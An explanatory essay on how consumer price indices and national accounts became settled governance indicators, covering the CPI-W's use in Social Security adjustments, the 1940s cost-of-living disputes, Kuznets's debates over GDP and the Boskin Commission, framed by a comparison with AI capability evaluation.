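# How price indices, national accounts and fish stock assessments became settled, and whether AI capability measurement is following the same path

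## What a governance indicator is and when it counts as settled

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to nearly 72 million retired and disabled people and surviving relatives. In most years it raises those payments by a percentage that it calculates from a price index, so no official chooses the figure. In October 2026 it announced a rise of 3.6 percent for 2027. That raises the average retired worker's monthly benefit from $2,095 to $2,170, according to AframNews' *Social Security Benefits to Rise 3.6% in 2027, Adding $75 on Average* (2026).

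Social Security's annual benefit increase is based on the Consumer Price Index for Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers (CPI-W), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes every month. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) explains that the increase is the growth in the index's July–September average over the highest such average in any earlier year, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent. For the payments of January 2025, the average had risen from 301.236 to 308.729, which gives 2.5 percent. Benefits do not fall when the index does. The third-quarter average dropped from 215.495 in 2008 to 211.001 in 2009 and recovered only to 214.136 in 2010, so pensioners got no increase in January 2010 or January 2011. Congress used to vote on each increase separately, at irregular intervals, until a 1972 law made increases automatic from 1975.

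Social Security payments now depend on the monthly price index. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Trump administration recalled some furloughed BLS staff to finish the September index so that the Social Security Administration could announce its benefit increase. All other releases from the statistical agencies stopped. *Οι συνταξιούχοι των ΗΠΑ λαμβάνουν αύξηση 2,8% στο εισόδημα κοινωνικής ασφάλισης* (Liberal.gr, 2025) reports that the announcement came less than an hour after the index.

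A governance indicator is a published number used in rules, in contracts or by officials to decide something. The producer is the body that compiles and publishes it, here the BLS. The measurand, a term from measurement science, is the exact quantity that the producer sets out to measure, as defined in writing. For the CPI-W, it is the average change in the prices paid by urban households that earn more than half their income from clerical or hourly-paid work and have at least one member who worked 37 weeks of the past twelve months. The purpose of the benefit increase, according to the Social Security Administration's *Cost-Of-Living-Adjustment* leaflet, is to protect the purchasing power of benefits, and most people who draw a pension no longer live on wages. Much of the dispute over the index comes from this mismatch between measurand and purpose.

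The following sections cover the histories of three indicators. National statistics offices compile consumer price indices, which track the cost of a basket of goods and services and weight each item by its share of spending. In the United States, a consumer price index triggers the benefit increase described above, and employers, unions and landlords write price indices into wage agreements and leases.

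National accounts are statistics that describe a whole economy. Their best-known figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. National statistics offices compile the accounts under an international standard, the System of National Accounts. The European Union limits a government's annual deficit to 3 percent of GDP and its debt to 60 percent. A country that breaches these limits can face a formal procedure in which the other governments demand corrections, and euro area members can also face fines.

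A stock assessment is an estimate of how many fish of one species live in an area and how hard fleets are fishing them. Scientists in government laboratories and international bodies produce it by fitting a mathematical model to catch records and research surveys. Regulators use it to set catch limits. American law bars a regional fishery council from setting a limit above the level its scientific advisers recommend, but European ministers may exceed the scientists' advice and sometimes have.

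Some people want to use numbers in a similar way for AI. In an AI capability evaluation, researchers give a model tasks, such as writing software or finding security flaws, and score the results. Developers and governments want to tie commitments to these scores, for example a promise not to release a model that scores above a set level until safeguards are ready. They want this because a limit fixed in advance is harder to waive once a product is waiting for release. But researchers still disagree about what many of the scores mean.

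### Four tests

People dispute price indices, GDP and fish counts all the time, and officials go on using them. "Settled indicator" is a working term for that condition. It and its tests are a definition made for this comparison, not one from the statistical literature. An indicator is settled if:

- its producer has defined the measurand in writing;
- its producer follows a public method that others could repeat;
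- there is a known procedure for changing the method;
- officials continue to use the number while disputes about it run.

The CPI-W meets the conditions. The definition of the households it covers is public, as are the BLS's methods for collecting and weighting prices, and calculating the benefit increase from the index takes only simple arithmetic. Changes are also made publicly. In 1978 the BLS revised the index and added a broader one for all urban consumers, and the Social Security Administration kept the wage-earner version by regulation. Outside panels can press for changes too, as the Boskin Commission, a group of economists appointed by the Senate Finance Committee, did in the 1990s. Meanwhile, the government continues to use the index to adjust benefits. Continued use alone is weak evidence that an indicator is settled, since officials may use a number only because a statute requires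 it, but it carries some weight when the other three conditions hold.

A settled indicator is not necessarily accurate. The households covered by the CPI-W make up about 30 percent of the US population. CBS News' *Social Security sets its 2027 COLA increase at 3.6%* (2026) notes that older people spend more on healthcare, and that those costs have tended to rise faster than prices in general. Even if the BLS measured prices for its chosen households perfectly, the result might still be the wrong figure for a pensioner.

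It also does not make the indicator undisputed. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, an advocacy group, thinks the present index shortchanges the elderly and backs two bills that would tie the increase to an experimental index for them. *SSA Announces 2.8 Percent Social Security COLA for 2026*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that the CPI-W overstates inflation. It points to the chained CPI, which accounts for shoppers who switch to cheaper goods and grows about 0.25 percentage points a year more slowly. The Social Security Administration estimates that switching to the chained index would close 16 percent of the programme's 75-year shortfall. Both groups accept that, in the meantime, the published formula sets the payment.

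A measure can be widely used before it is settled. Craftsmen were selling thermometers in 1693, when the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked the degrees to his own standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher of science Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, quotes the complaint. Readings from different makers' thermometers were therefore hard to compare. The Royal Society of London was still trying to make thermometers more consistent in 1776, when it appointed a committee for the purpose, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

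### Checking a measure when there is no better one

Nobody had a perfect thermometer to check the others against. Statisticians likewise have no more accurate measure of the price level to check their indices against, and fishery scientists cannot count every fish in the sea. Chang's account of how scientists overcame this problem in measuring temperature is therefore somewhat useful outside physics.

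Chang told The HPS Podcast, in *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, that his book began when he asked how anyone knows that a thermometer is correct. One could check a mercury thermometer by plotting the mercury's volume against the real temperature and seeing whether the line is straight, but the real temperature has to come from a thermometer one already trusts. One could instead use a theory of how liquids expand with heat, but physicists need trustworthy thermometers to get evidence for such a theory. Chang calls this the problem of nomic (lawlike) measurement. An observer wants to know a quantity X, can see only another quantity Y, and so needs a law X = *f*(Y). Experiment cannot establish *f* unless the observer already has values of X.

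Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between the freezing and boiling points of water, even when makers had fixed those points at 0 and 100 degrees. Where mercury stood at 50, alcohol stood at 44 and water at 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid by mixing ice-cold and boiling water in known proportions, calculating the temperature of each mixture, and seeing which thermometer came closest. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* notes on Chang's second chapter give his results. At a calculated 40 degrees, on a scale that ran to 80, mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol showed 33.7 and water 19.2. However, De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing experiments were of little use until somebody had settled that point.

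Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s with a weaker requirement. He reasoned that a type of thermometer can give true temperatures only if thermometers of that type agree with each other. Chang calls this test comparability, and it needs almost no theory. Mercury thermometers failed it at high temperatures because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with different glass, read 354. Air thermometers that Regnault filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so he adopted air thermometers for all temperatures above 100 degrees.

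Regnault had shown consistency, which doesn't guarantee truth. Two types of instrument could each pass his test and still contradict one another, and Chang concedes that the test can't show which is right. But a producer can always run the test. The equivalent for a statistical agency is to check whether two teams with the same data and the same written method get the same number, which is the reason to demand a method that others can repeat.

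Even after he had discredited mercury thermometers, Regnault also used them inside his air apparatus to measure the temperature of a little air in some thin tubes, where their errors hardly mattered. Chang sees a general pattern in this sort of borrowing, which he calls epistemic iteration. NYU's notes on the later chapters of *Inventing Temperature* give his definition of it as a process in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before to better serve certain aims of knowledge. Investigators work with an imperfect standard and use what they learn to correct it. For temperature, the first standard was the human body. People trusted early heat-indicating devices because the liquid rose when they felt warmer. Then they noticed that the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand from a hot bucket and warm to a hand from a cold one, while the device gives one reading, and they began to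 trust the device over the hand. Chang judges progress by qualities such as precision and consistency, because nobody can observe how close a standard is to the truth. He also allows that iteration can lead nowhere, as with the alchemists' search for gold.

It is unclear how far this carries over to social statistics. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018), a conference abstract on measures of quality of life, argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not the meaning of quality of life. If so, repeated correction may have no fixed target. The three indicators probably differ here. The North Sea contains a definite number of cod at any moment, however badly scientists estimate it. The cost of living is less definite, because it depends on a changeable judgement about which purchases leave a household equally well off. A price index can therefore become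 more consistent and precise for decades while people still disagree about what it should measure.

### Why distrusted agencies adopt strict rules

Chang's scientists corrected their instruments because they wanted better ones. A government agency's reasons for publishing its method and inviting criticism are less obvious. The historian Theodore Porter argued in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), that insistence on impersonal rules is a response to distrust. Professions have to calculate when they are too weak and exposed to rely on their own judgement, as professions with secure standing can.

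American accountants are one of his cases. In the 1920s and 1930s their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on professional interpretation. Regulators wanted uniform categories, and the profession eventually created its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. In a review of the book, Hagendijk contrasts the accountants with British actuaries, who faced similar demands in the nineteenth century and successfully refused to spell out their criteria.

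Porter's longest example is cost-benefit analysis. A 1936 law required the US Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. The Corps was used to friendly congressional committees and loose methods. Then electric utilities and railroads, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent representatives to the hearings and made the engineers explain their sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. The Corps faced a more serious challenge from another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive made the balance of irrigation and flood-control benefits the basis for choosing between them. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps,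 President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Cost-benefit analysis had legal force and was in constant use, but it lacked a repeatable method. Uniform methods followed, under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts.

The engineers had not wanted this. Twenty-five years after the book, in an essay also called *Trust in Numbers*, Porter described how they had first defended themselves against critics by claiming that everything was a matter of calculation, and how the critics then held them to the claim in hearings and lawsuits. His evidence, a handful of historical cases, does more to explain why an agency accepts rules than to show that the rules produce good decisions. Porter himself points out that company accounts can be perfectly legal and still thoroughly misleading. But discretion can fail too. *In Numbers We Trust*,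 a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, blames the British epidemic of "mad cow" disease largely on the complacency of a closed and informal style of regulation, under which the government had not even created a database of affected herds.

Strict rules also get in the way of the correction that Chang describes, because an agency that can never change its method will keep repeating its errors. But if it can change the method whenever it sees an improvement, it loses the protection that rules give. The tests therefore include a known procedure for changing the method. Suppose the BLS concluded that a slower-growing formula was better for the CPI-W. Adopting it would lower every later pension increase, and if statisticians made the change on their own authority, without an established procedure, they would have a hard time persuading pensioners that accuracy was the reason.

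## Agreeing on what is being measured

In the 1940s the BLS published the forerunner of today's consumer price indices as a "cost-of-living index", and the name caused years of dispute. The agency's statisticians were tracking the price of a fixed list of goods, while trade unions wanted to know how much money a worker's family needed to live properly. Neither side could prove the other wrong by checking the arithmetic. In *The Cost of Living in America*, the historian Thomas Stapleford (2009) argues that statistical calculations inevitably require political judgements. This dispute is a good example, although part of it was about facts.

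### The wartime quarrel

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics developed its consumer price index during the First World War, when prices in shipbuilding towns were rising fast and wage negotiators needed a figure for the increase. *The Hidden Politics of 'Affordability'* (Grewal, Reddy and Shah, 2026) recounts that Royal Meeker, the commissioner at the time, thought the minimum American standard should "support life in decency and health". But the index tracked the prices of what workers' families bought, whether or not those purchases were enough for a decent life.

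The ambiguity mattered more once the government began using the index to set pay. In 1933 Congress cut federal salaries by 15 percent because the index had fallen by more than 20 percent since 1928. Federal unions objected that the BLS was still using a list of goods from a 1917–19 spending survey. *Isador Lubin*, a chapter of the BLS's centennial history, reports that a follow-up survey of federal employees in Washington found that prices had fallen by only about 15 percent on average.

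Still more came to depend on the index in July 1942, when the National War Labor Board, which ruled on wartime wage disputes, decided a case at four steel companies. The index had risen by about 15 percent between January 1941 and May 1942, so the board capped general wage increases since January 1941 at 15 percent. In October it extended this "Little Steel" formula to all industries. *The Consumers' Price Index* (Lehman 1949), a staff memorandum for a congressional committee, traces the index's great prominence to this rule. By June 1943 the index was 24 percent above its January 1941 level, but the limit on wage increases was still 15 percent. The official figure already supported the unions' case for a raise, but the unions thought prices had risen even more.

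Some unions had been collecting shop prices themselves. In Detroit their results differed substantially from the BLS's, but the difference was insignificant when they repeated the survey with BLS techniques. In the 1920s the BLS index had also differed from a rival index from the National Industrial Conference Board, a research body backed by employers. *Cost of Living Indexes Compared* found that this gap tended to disappear once both indexes were on the same basis. The BLS method thus passed the test that Regnault applied to his thermometers. The unions could accept that the method was repeatable and still think that the BLS was measuring the wrong thing.

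The BLS's acting commissioner, A. Ford Hinrichs, told the unions that his job was to "make it better so that nobody else will scrap it". At his request, the Secretary of Labor, Frances Perkins, asked the American Statistical Association for a review. Its committee, under Frederick Mills, reported in October 1943 that the index was trustworthy within its limits, and that much of the trouble came from people using it for purposes it did not suit. The committee said the government would need separate indices for particular areas, industries and income levels if it wanted wages to follow workers' actual living costs.

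Labour leaders had meanwhile gone to the White House to protest, as Time reported, and President Roosevelt set up a committee of union, business and government members under the War Labor Board's chairman, William Davis. In January 1944 its two labour members, George Meany of the American Federation of Labor (AFL) and R. J. Thomas of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), submitted their own *Recommended report for the Presidential Committee on the Cost of Living* (Meany and Thomas, 1944). It estimated that living costs had risen at least 43.5 percent from January 1941 to December 1943, compared with 23.5 percent in the BLS index.

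They attributed the gap to goods becoming shoddier at the same price, cheap lines vanishing from the shops, and the index leaving out rented rooms, restaurant meals and the cost of moving to another city for war work. The BLS replied that the two men were "absolutely wrong", and Davis asked three outside experts to judge. Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research chaired the group, which also included the economists Simon Kuznets and Margaret Reid.

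Mitchell's committee reported in June 1944 that the BLS had competently measured the prices of goods that workers' families customarily bought. The committee estimated that the index understated the rise in prices by 3 to 4 percentage points, mainly because the quality of goods had fallen. Davis later added half a point for the small cities that the index did not cover. The reviewers therefore accepted that about 4 of the 20 disputed points were errors in measuring what the index was meant to measure.

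The other 16 or so are harder to sort. Some came from claims that proved wrong. Restaurant prices, for instance, turned out to have risen about as fast as food prices in shops, as the BLS had assumed. Others came from measuring how much families spent, not just how much prices rose. A family that eats out more often because of rationing, or pays for two homes because the father works at a distant shipyard, spends more even if no price has changed. An index based on a fixed list of goods cannot measure this, as the BLS had told the public in a 1942 pamphlet.

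Without waiting for the experts, Meany accused the BLS at a conference that June of going along with an effort to freeze wages. He also said that the AFL had never agreed to tie wages to the cost of living, since it wanted them to rise with productivity. A better index would not have answered that objection. The National War Labor Board reviewed the wage formula at the request of the AFL and several CIO unions, and the formula stayed in place. After the war the government relaxed it to allow for a 33 percent rise in living costs, which included 5 points on top of the official index for poor quality and missing goods. The BLS mentioned the 5 points in its monthly release but kept them out of the index, so officials could change the wage rule without changing the statistic.

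### A narrower name and a second measure

Mitchell's committee made one explicit recommendation, which was to change the index's name. Union research directors, who had questioned the title as early as 1940, agreed in January 1945 on "Consumers' Price Index for Moderate Income Families in Large Cities". Perkins opposed the change, saying that people understood the old title and that the critics would like the index no better under a new one. Her successor approved the change that July.

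She was partly right. In 1951 the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers attacked the renamed index as biased towards employers and issued their own. Later in the decade, business economists complained that the index included too many luxuries and should reflect a family's reasonable needs. Time's 1957 article *The Cost of Living* noted that people still commonly called it the cost-of-living index. But the new name did limit the BLS's claim to something it could defend. AI researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a benchmark labelled "reasoning" tests reasoning, a question they call construct validity.

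The unions also got a measure closer to the one they wanted. In 1945 the House Appropriations Committee told the BLS to find out what it cost a worker's family to live in a large city. With advice from experts on nutrition and consumption, the agency listed the goods a family of four needed for a "modest but adequate" standard of living and priced them in 34 cities. It published the results in 1948. That year General Motors and the United Automobile Workers signed a contract that adjusted wages every quarter by the price index, not the family budget.

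### The same goods or the same standard of living

Renaming the index did not settle what it should measure. Economists had already proposed an alternative, a cost-of-living index in a technical sense, which tracks the money a household needs to stay as well off as before. This index can differ from one that prices a fixed set of goods, even when everyone agrees on the prices.

Suppose a household buys 10 kilos of beef and 10 kilos of chicken, each at $4 a kilo, and spends $80. Beef then rises to $8. The same shopping now costs $120, so a fixed-goods index rises by 50 percent. But the household can buy less beef and more chicken. Suppose its satisfaction depends on the two quantities multiplied together, a standard textbook assumption. It can then reach its old level with about 7.1 kilos of beef and 14.1 of chicken, because 7.1 times 14.1 is about 100, the same as 10 times 10. That costs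 about $113, so its cost of living has risen by 41 percent.

The Russian economist Alexander Konüs worked out the general idea in 1924. Let *C*(*p*, *u*) be the least money that buys living standard *u* at prices *p*. The two indices are:

- cost-of-living index = *C*(*p*₁, *u*₀) / *C*(*p*₀, *u*₀)
- fixed-goods index = *p*₁*q*₀ / *p*₀*q*₀

Here *q*₀ is the original shopping, *u*₀ is the living standard it gave, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later dates. A household with enough money to buy *q*₀ again can always reach *u*₀, so *C*(*p*₁, *u*₀) is never more than *p*₁*q*₀. If the household originally reached *u*₀ at the lowest possible cost, the denominators are equal, and the fixed-goods index is an upper limit on the cost of living. Greenlees, who ran the BLS price index programme in the 1990s, writes in *The BLS Response to the Boskin Commission Report* that the BLS was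 long comfortable describing its index this way.

The proof assumes that the same goods stay on sale at the same quality, which was not the case in 1943. Mitchell's committee observed that people care most about the "real price", the cost of a given quantity of usefulness. If a shirt costs the same but wears out in half the time, its real price has roughly doubled. The committee decided against measuring real prices because it knew of no satisfactory way to do so. Allowing for changes in quality would have raised the index in wartime. By the 1990s goods were improving, and economists were using the same reasoning to argue that the index rose too fast. The Minneapolis Fed's *Taking the Measure of Prices and Inflation* (2011) notes this reversal in the critics' complaints. The reversal is one reason to doubt that either concept permanently favours workers or employers.

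One argument for the cost-of-living concept is that a government raising pensions to protect people from inflation should want to know how much money would leave them as well off as before. The concept also helps statisticians when a product changes or disappears, because they can look for the difference this makes to the buyer, whereas a fixed list gives them no guidance once an item on it no longer exists.

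The case against it is that nobody observes satisfaction, so statisticians have to infer it from purchases, using assumptions like the one about beef and chicken. They also have to average across millions of households with different tastes and incomes, and the result describes no actual family. Grewal and colleagues also object on moral grounds. They think a measure of satisfied preferences has replaced the older question of what a family needs, while appearing to be a neutral technique. A fixed list at least makes the choice of what to count visible, and it is easier to explain to someone whose pay depends on it.

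Countries have chosen different objectives for their price indices. The United States accepts the cost-of-living concept, as the BLS commissioner, Katharine Abraham, told Congress in January 1997, a month after the Boskin Commission recommended it. Sweden does too. Britain and Australia reject it, as Greenlees notes, and the European Union's harmonised index tracks the prices of what households buy without trying to hold their well-being constant. This suits the EU index's main use, since the European Central Bank needs a measure of inflation and does not have to compensate households for it.

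The practical difference is smaller than these labels suggest. The US agency never turned its main index into a full cost-of-living index, partly because current spending data arrive too late for a monthly figure. Instead, it began publishing the chained CPI in 2002 and kept the older indices. Users could choose the one that fitted their purpose, although Congress chooses the index used to adjust pensions.

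That same year, a National Research Council panel led by Charles Schultze, a former chief economic adviser to President Carter, reported on the question. *At What Price?* (2002) named the fixed-basket measure the "cost-of-goods index". The panel's economists and statisticians could not agree on which concept should govern the CPI. Some thought only the cost-of-living framework could guide decisions about substitution and quality. Others thought it required more knowledge of people's preferences than statisticians have, and preferred to start from goods and prices.

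They agreed on much of the practical advice anyway. For example, they did not want the index to include changes in conditions outside the market. A harsh winter or a rise in crime makes it more expensive to live as well as before, but most people wouldn't call that inflation. *The Consumer Price Index* (Schultze 2003) puts the choice of objective first among the issues the panel faced. The Social Security Administration kept using the index to adjust benefits despite the panel's disagreement.

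### What counts as production

Kuznets, who had helped to judge the price index, was also in a dispute about national income. He had led the work on the first official US estimates, which went to the Senate in 1934. He thought the total should count what the economy provides for people to enjoy and leave out the costs of providing it. That would exclude most military spending, which may be necessary but serves to protect the conditions under which people consume.

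Economists at the Commerce Department, led by Milton Gilbert, wanted to count everything the government bought because war planners urgently needed to know how much the country could divert to weapons. In 1942 they published estimates of gross national product, a close relative of GDP, on that basis. Officials who subtracted war spending from a total that did not fully include it would overestimate how far civilian consumption had to fall.

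Kuznets understood this use well, since he worked for the War Production Board during the war and helped to show that the armed forces were ordering more than the economy could make. *A Record of 1944 and Plans for 1945* (Mitchell, 1945) announced his monograph *National Product in Wartime* as a study of how to treat war output. As a compromise, Kuznets proposed counting weapons in national product during a war for national survival, when victory is an end in itself alongside consumption, and treating them as a cost again in peacetime.

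The Commerce Department kept counting government purchases in national product after the war, and Kuznets and the Department's economists debated the practice in an economics journal in 1948. Kuznets thought the Department's method counted some things twice. If a factory hires a watchman, his wages go into the price of its goods, and the accountants count them once. If the city provides a policeman to do the same job, the accountants count the goods and then add the policeman's wages. Gilbert and his colleagues at the Department replied that national product measures output, not welfare. They argued that statisticians do not judge whether whisky is good for the buyer, and should not have to judge which government purchases are worthwhile.

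Both arguments have merit. The Department's rule spares statisticians from judging each purchase, but treating all government services as final products is itself a generous judgement. The choice of definition makes a large difference in wartime. American output boomed in the early 1940s on the Department's definition, but most of the boom disappears on Kuznets's peacetime definition. The Department's convention prevailed, and the first international standard for national accounts adopted it in 1953.

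Kuznets and the Department both excluded unpaid housework. In his 1934 report, Kuznets acknowledged that the services of housewives were very large but left them out, partly because he had no reliable way to value them. Reid made the opposing case the same year in *Economics of Household Production*. Under the test she proposed, which accountants still use, an activity is productive if a person could pay somebody else to do it, so cooking counts but eating does not.

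Because national income leaves out unpaid housework, it falls when a man marries his housekeeper, as the economist A. C. Pigou pointed out, although the same person does the same work. The distortion is larger when a whole society changes. As women took paid jobs and families bought childcare and ready meals, measured output grew by the full value of the new purchases, with nothing subtracted for the unpaid work they replaced.

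National accountants leave unpaid housework out of GDP mainly for practical reasons. A statistician could value an hour of childcare at a nanny's wage or at the wage the parent gives up, and for a surgeon the two differ widely. Unpaid work also brings in no tax and responds little to interest rates, so including it would make the total less useful to a finance ministry or a central bank. And if all housework were treated as production, nearly every adult would count as employed. The accountants are not consistent, though, since they include the vegetables a family grows and eats and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, but not the family's cooking. Some statistical offices value housework in separate "satellite" accounts published alongside GDP.

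### Are the conventions arbitrary?

The philosopher David Lewis, in his 1969 book *Convention*, called a convention arbitrary if a different one would have served about as well, provided everybody had followed it. Driving on the left is the standard example. A few choices in these statistics are arbitrary in this sense, such as setting an index to 100 in a particular year.

The disputed choices mostly fail this test. Counting housework would give a different history of economic growth, and excluding weapons would have left planners in 1942 with a less useful total. Pensioners would receive less under a slower-growing price index. People had reasons for each convention, many of them about what statisticians could measure and what the government needed at the time. Those reasons don't show that the chosen measure is the best one for other purposes. *Measuring Progress*, a review essay on the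 history of American economic indicators, similarly argues that statistics come out of political contests and are also the data people use to understand the economy.

Publishing a second number for a second purpose is probably the best way around the problem. But an agency has to keep producing that number without a contract or statute that depends on it. When its funding was shrinking in the early 1980s, the BLS stopped producing its family budgets but kept the consumer price index, which by then the law required every month.

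## Review commissions and the US consumer price index

In January 1995 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate Finance Committee that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about one percentage point a year. Slightly under a third of federal spending rose automatically with consumer prices, as did the income tax brackets, so the cost of even a small error would grow every year. In June the committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University, to find out how large the error was. They reported in December 1996 that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed several of its methods over the next few years, but it had started some of the changes before the commission met. Congress never used the 1.1 figure to set benefits.

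### How the BLS combines prices

The BLS builds the index in two stages. In the mid-1990s its staff collected about 71,000 prices from some 22,000 outlets, and gathered information on housing separately. Statisticians first combined the prices within each category of goods and each area, producing, for example, an index for apples in Chicago. There were 207 categories and 44 areas, which made 9,108 small indices. They then averaged these into a national figure, weighting each by its share of household spending. The spending shares came from surveys of 1982–84, and the BLS used them until 1998.

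Both stages average price changes, and there is more than one way to take an average. Let *r* be an item's price now divided by its price at the start, and *w* its share of spending at the start. Then:

- fixed-basket (Laspeyres) index = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + …
- geometric mean index = *r*₁^*w*₁ × *r*₂^*w*₂ × …

Suppose people spend equal amounts on two kinds of apple, each priced at $1, and the price of one kind then doubles. The fixed-basket index is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.50, the cost of the original apples relative to before. The geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 1, or 1.41. This is correct if shoppers keep spending the same share of their money on each kind, and so buy fewer of the expensive apples. The household that replaced some of its beef with chicken did this, so its cost of living also rose by 41 percent. Apple buyers may switch more readily, in which case 1.41 is still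 too high. A tenant whose rent goes up usually cannot switch, so 1.50 is closer to the truth.

If the price of the first apple then falls back to $1, every price is where it began, so the index should return to 1. It does if the statistician prices the same apples throughout, because one of each costs $2, then $3, then $2 again. But if the statistician takes a new arithmetic average in the second month and again gives each kind half the weight, the result is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75, because the first apple's price has halved and the second's has not changed. Multiplying the two months together gives 1.50 × 0.75 = 1.125, or 12.5 percent inflation, although no price has changed since the start. The second month's weights cause the error. Equal weights assume equal spending, which means that people buy half as many of the first apple when it costs twice as much as the second, so the fall in its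 price counts for too little. Geometric means do not have this problem, since 1.41 × 0.71 is 1, apart from rounding.

This is formula bias, and the BLS had a version of it from 1978. When a new item entered the sample, statisticians calculated its weight from a price close to the one they then used in the index. If coffee was on sale that month, the low price made the quantity bought look large, so the return to the normal price counted for too much. Nobody noticed for about fifteen years. The *Final Report of the Advisory Commission to Study the Consumer Price Index* (Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues, 1996) illustrates the problem incorrectly. It follows a single beef price that rises by 60 percent and falls by 37.5 percent, and adds the two changes to get a spurious rise of 22.5 percent. The changes cancel out when multiplied together, and the bias can arise only with at least two prices.

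Statisticians can do better at the second stage, because household surveys eventually show how spending moved between categories. In the commission's example, beef and chicken both cost $1 a pound and a shopper buys a pound of each. Beef then rises to $1.60 and chicken falls to $0.80, and the shopper buys 0.8 pounds of beef and 2 pounds of chicken. The original basket now costs $2.40 instead of $2.00, an index of 1.20. The new basket costs $2.88 and would have cost $2.80 at the old prices, an index of 1.03. The first figure overstates the rise in the cost of living and the second understates it. The geometric mean of the two, which economists call the Fisher ideal index, is 1.11. Formulas like this, which use spending from both dates and come close to a true cost-of-living index, are called superlative. Statisticians can't calculate them until the later spending data are available.

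### Two commissions with different instructions

The US government had asked outsiders to review its price statistics once before. In 1961 a committee under the economist George Stigler reported to the Bureau of the Budget on consumer, producer and farm prices. Robert Gordon, a member of the Boskin Commission, compares the two reviews in *The Boskin Commission Report and its Aftermath*. Stigler's committee had money to commission new research, including a well-known paper by Zvi Griliches on car prices. It did not estimate the size of the bias in any index, and concluded only that virtually all economists would agree there was an upward bias. It also recommended that the BLS set up a price research unit and choose the goods and shops in its survey by random sampling.

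The BLS did both. It introduced the sampling in 1978, but the way it weighted the sampled items created formula bias. BLS economists later found the bias and worked out how to remove it, and the research unit was central to that work. Stigler's committee had a large effect on the index, but the effect took decades and the public hardly noticed. Gordon thinks the public paid little attention largely because benefits and tax brackets did not yet rise with the index.

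The Boskin Commission had no research budget, only travel expenses, and its mandate required a single figure for the overall bias. The five members, who again included Griliches, divided up the existing studies, many of them by BLS staff, and drew a number from them. They first announced 1.5 points in an interim report of September 1995, and expected changes that the BLS was already planning to bring it down to 1.0. The final figure had four parts:

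| Source of bias | What the BLS did not count | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-level substitution | Shoppers switching between categories, such as from beef to chicken | 0.15 |
| Lower-level substitution | Shoppers switching within a category, such as between kinds of apple | 0.25 |
| New outlets | Shoppers moving to cheaper shops | 0.10 |
| New products and quality change | Better goods, and new goods that entered the index late | 0.60 |
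| Total | | 1.10 |

The members considered a bias of 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a year plausible. For the period before 1996 they estimated about 1.3 points, because the BLS had only just finished removing formula bias.

The first two parts came mostly from BLS research that compared the official index with one built from the same data by a better formula. The outlet figure needed more interpretation. BLS staff compared prices within the same shop from month to month, so when a shopper left a department store for Wal-Mart, the index showed no fall in price. This treated Wal-Mart's lower prices as if they only made up for worse service. The commission took Wal-Mart's growth into by far the largest retail chain in about fifteen years as evidence that most customers thought they were better off.

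To estimate the bias from quality change and new products, the members split the index into 27 categories and gave each an annual rate of bias. They had good evidence for some categories, including medical care. The health economist David Cutler and his colleagues had priced heart attack treatment in two ways. A traditional index, which follows the price of hospital days and doctors' time, rose by 3.3 percent a year from 1983 to 1994, while an index that allowed for the extra years patients lived fell by 1.1 percent a year. A study of cataract surgery found a similar gap. The commission chose a lower bias estimate of 3 percent a year for doctors' and hospital services.

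The members had almost no research on food. They asked how much a shopper would pay to choose from a modern supermarket instead of the narrower range available thirty years earlier. They suggested 10 percent, or 20 percent for fresh fruit and vegetables, and spread it over the thirty years, which gives 0.3 percent a year for most food. They reasoned much as they had about food when they considered air conditioning and better appliances in flats. They assigned zero bias to eight categories, including heating fuel, tobacco and health insurance, because they knew of no reason to think otherwise.

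Multiplying each rate by the category's share of spending gives a total of 0.61. Medical care and household electronics together accounted for less than a tenth of spending but about half of that total. The commission's evidence was also best in these areas, so the guesses about supermarkets affect the final figure less than one might expect.

### The objections

Economists mostly accepted the figures for substitution. They argued over the 0.60.

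Abraham, the BLS commissioner, and her staff objected that the commission's members had too readily applied findings about one product to others. For instance, the figure for toys and sporting goods came from Gordon's research on household appliances. In *The Boskin Commission Report*, a 2006 retrospective, Gordon answers that assuming zero bias where no study exists is just as subjective. That is a good reply if the aim is the best available guess of the total, because even people who have never studied toys would expect them to have improved.

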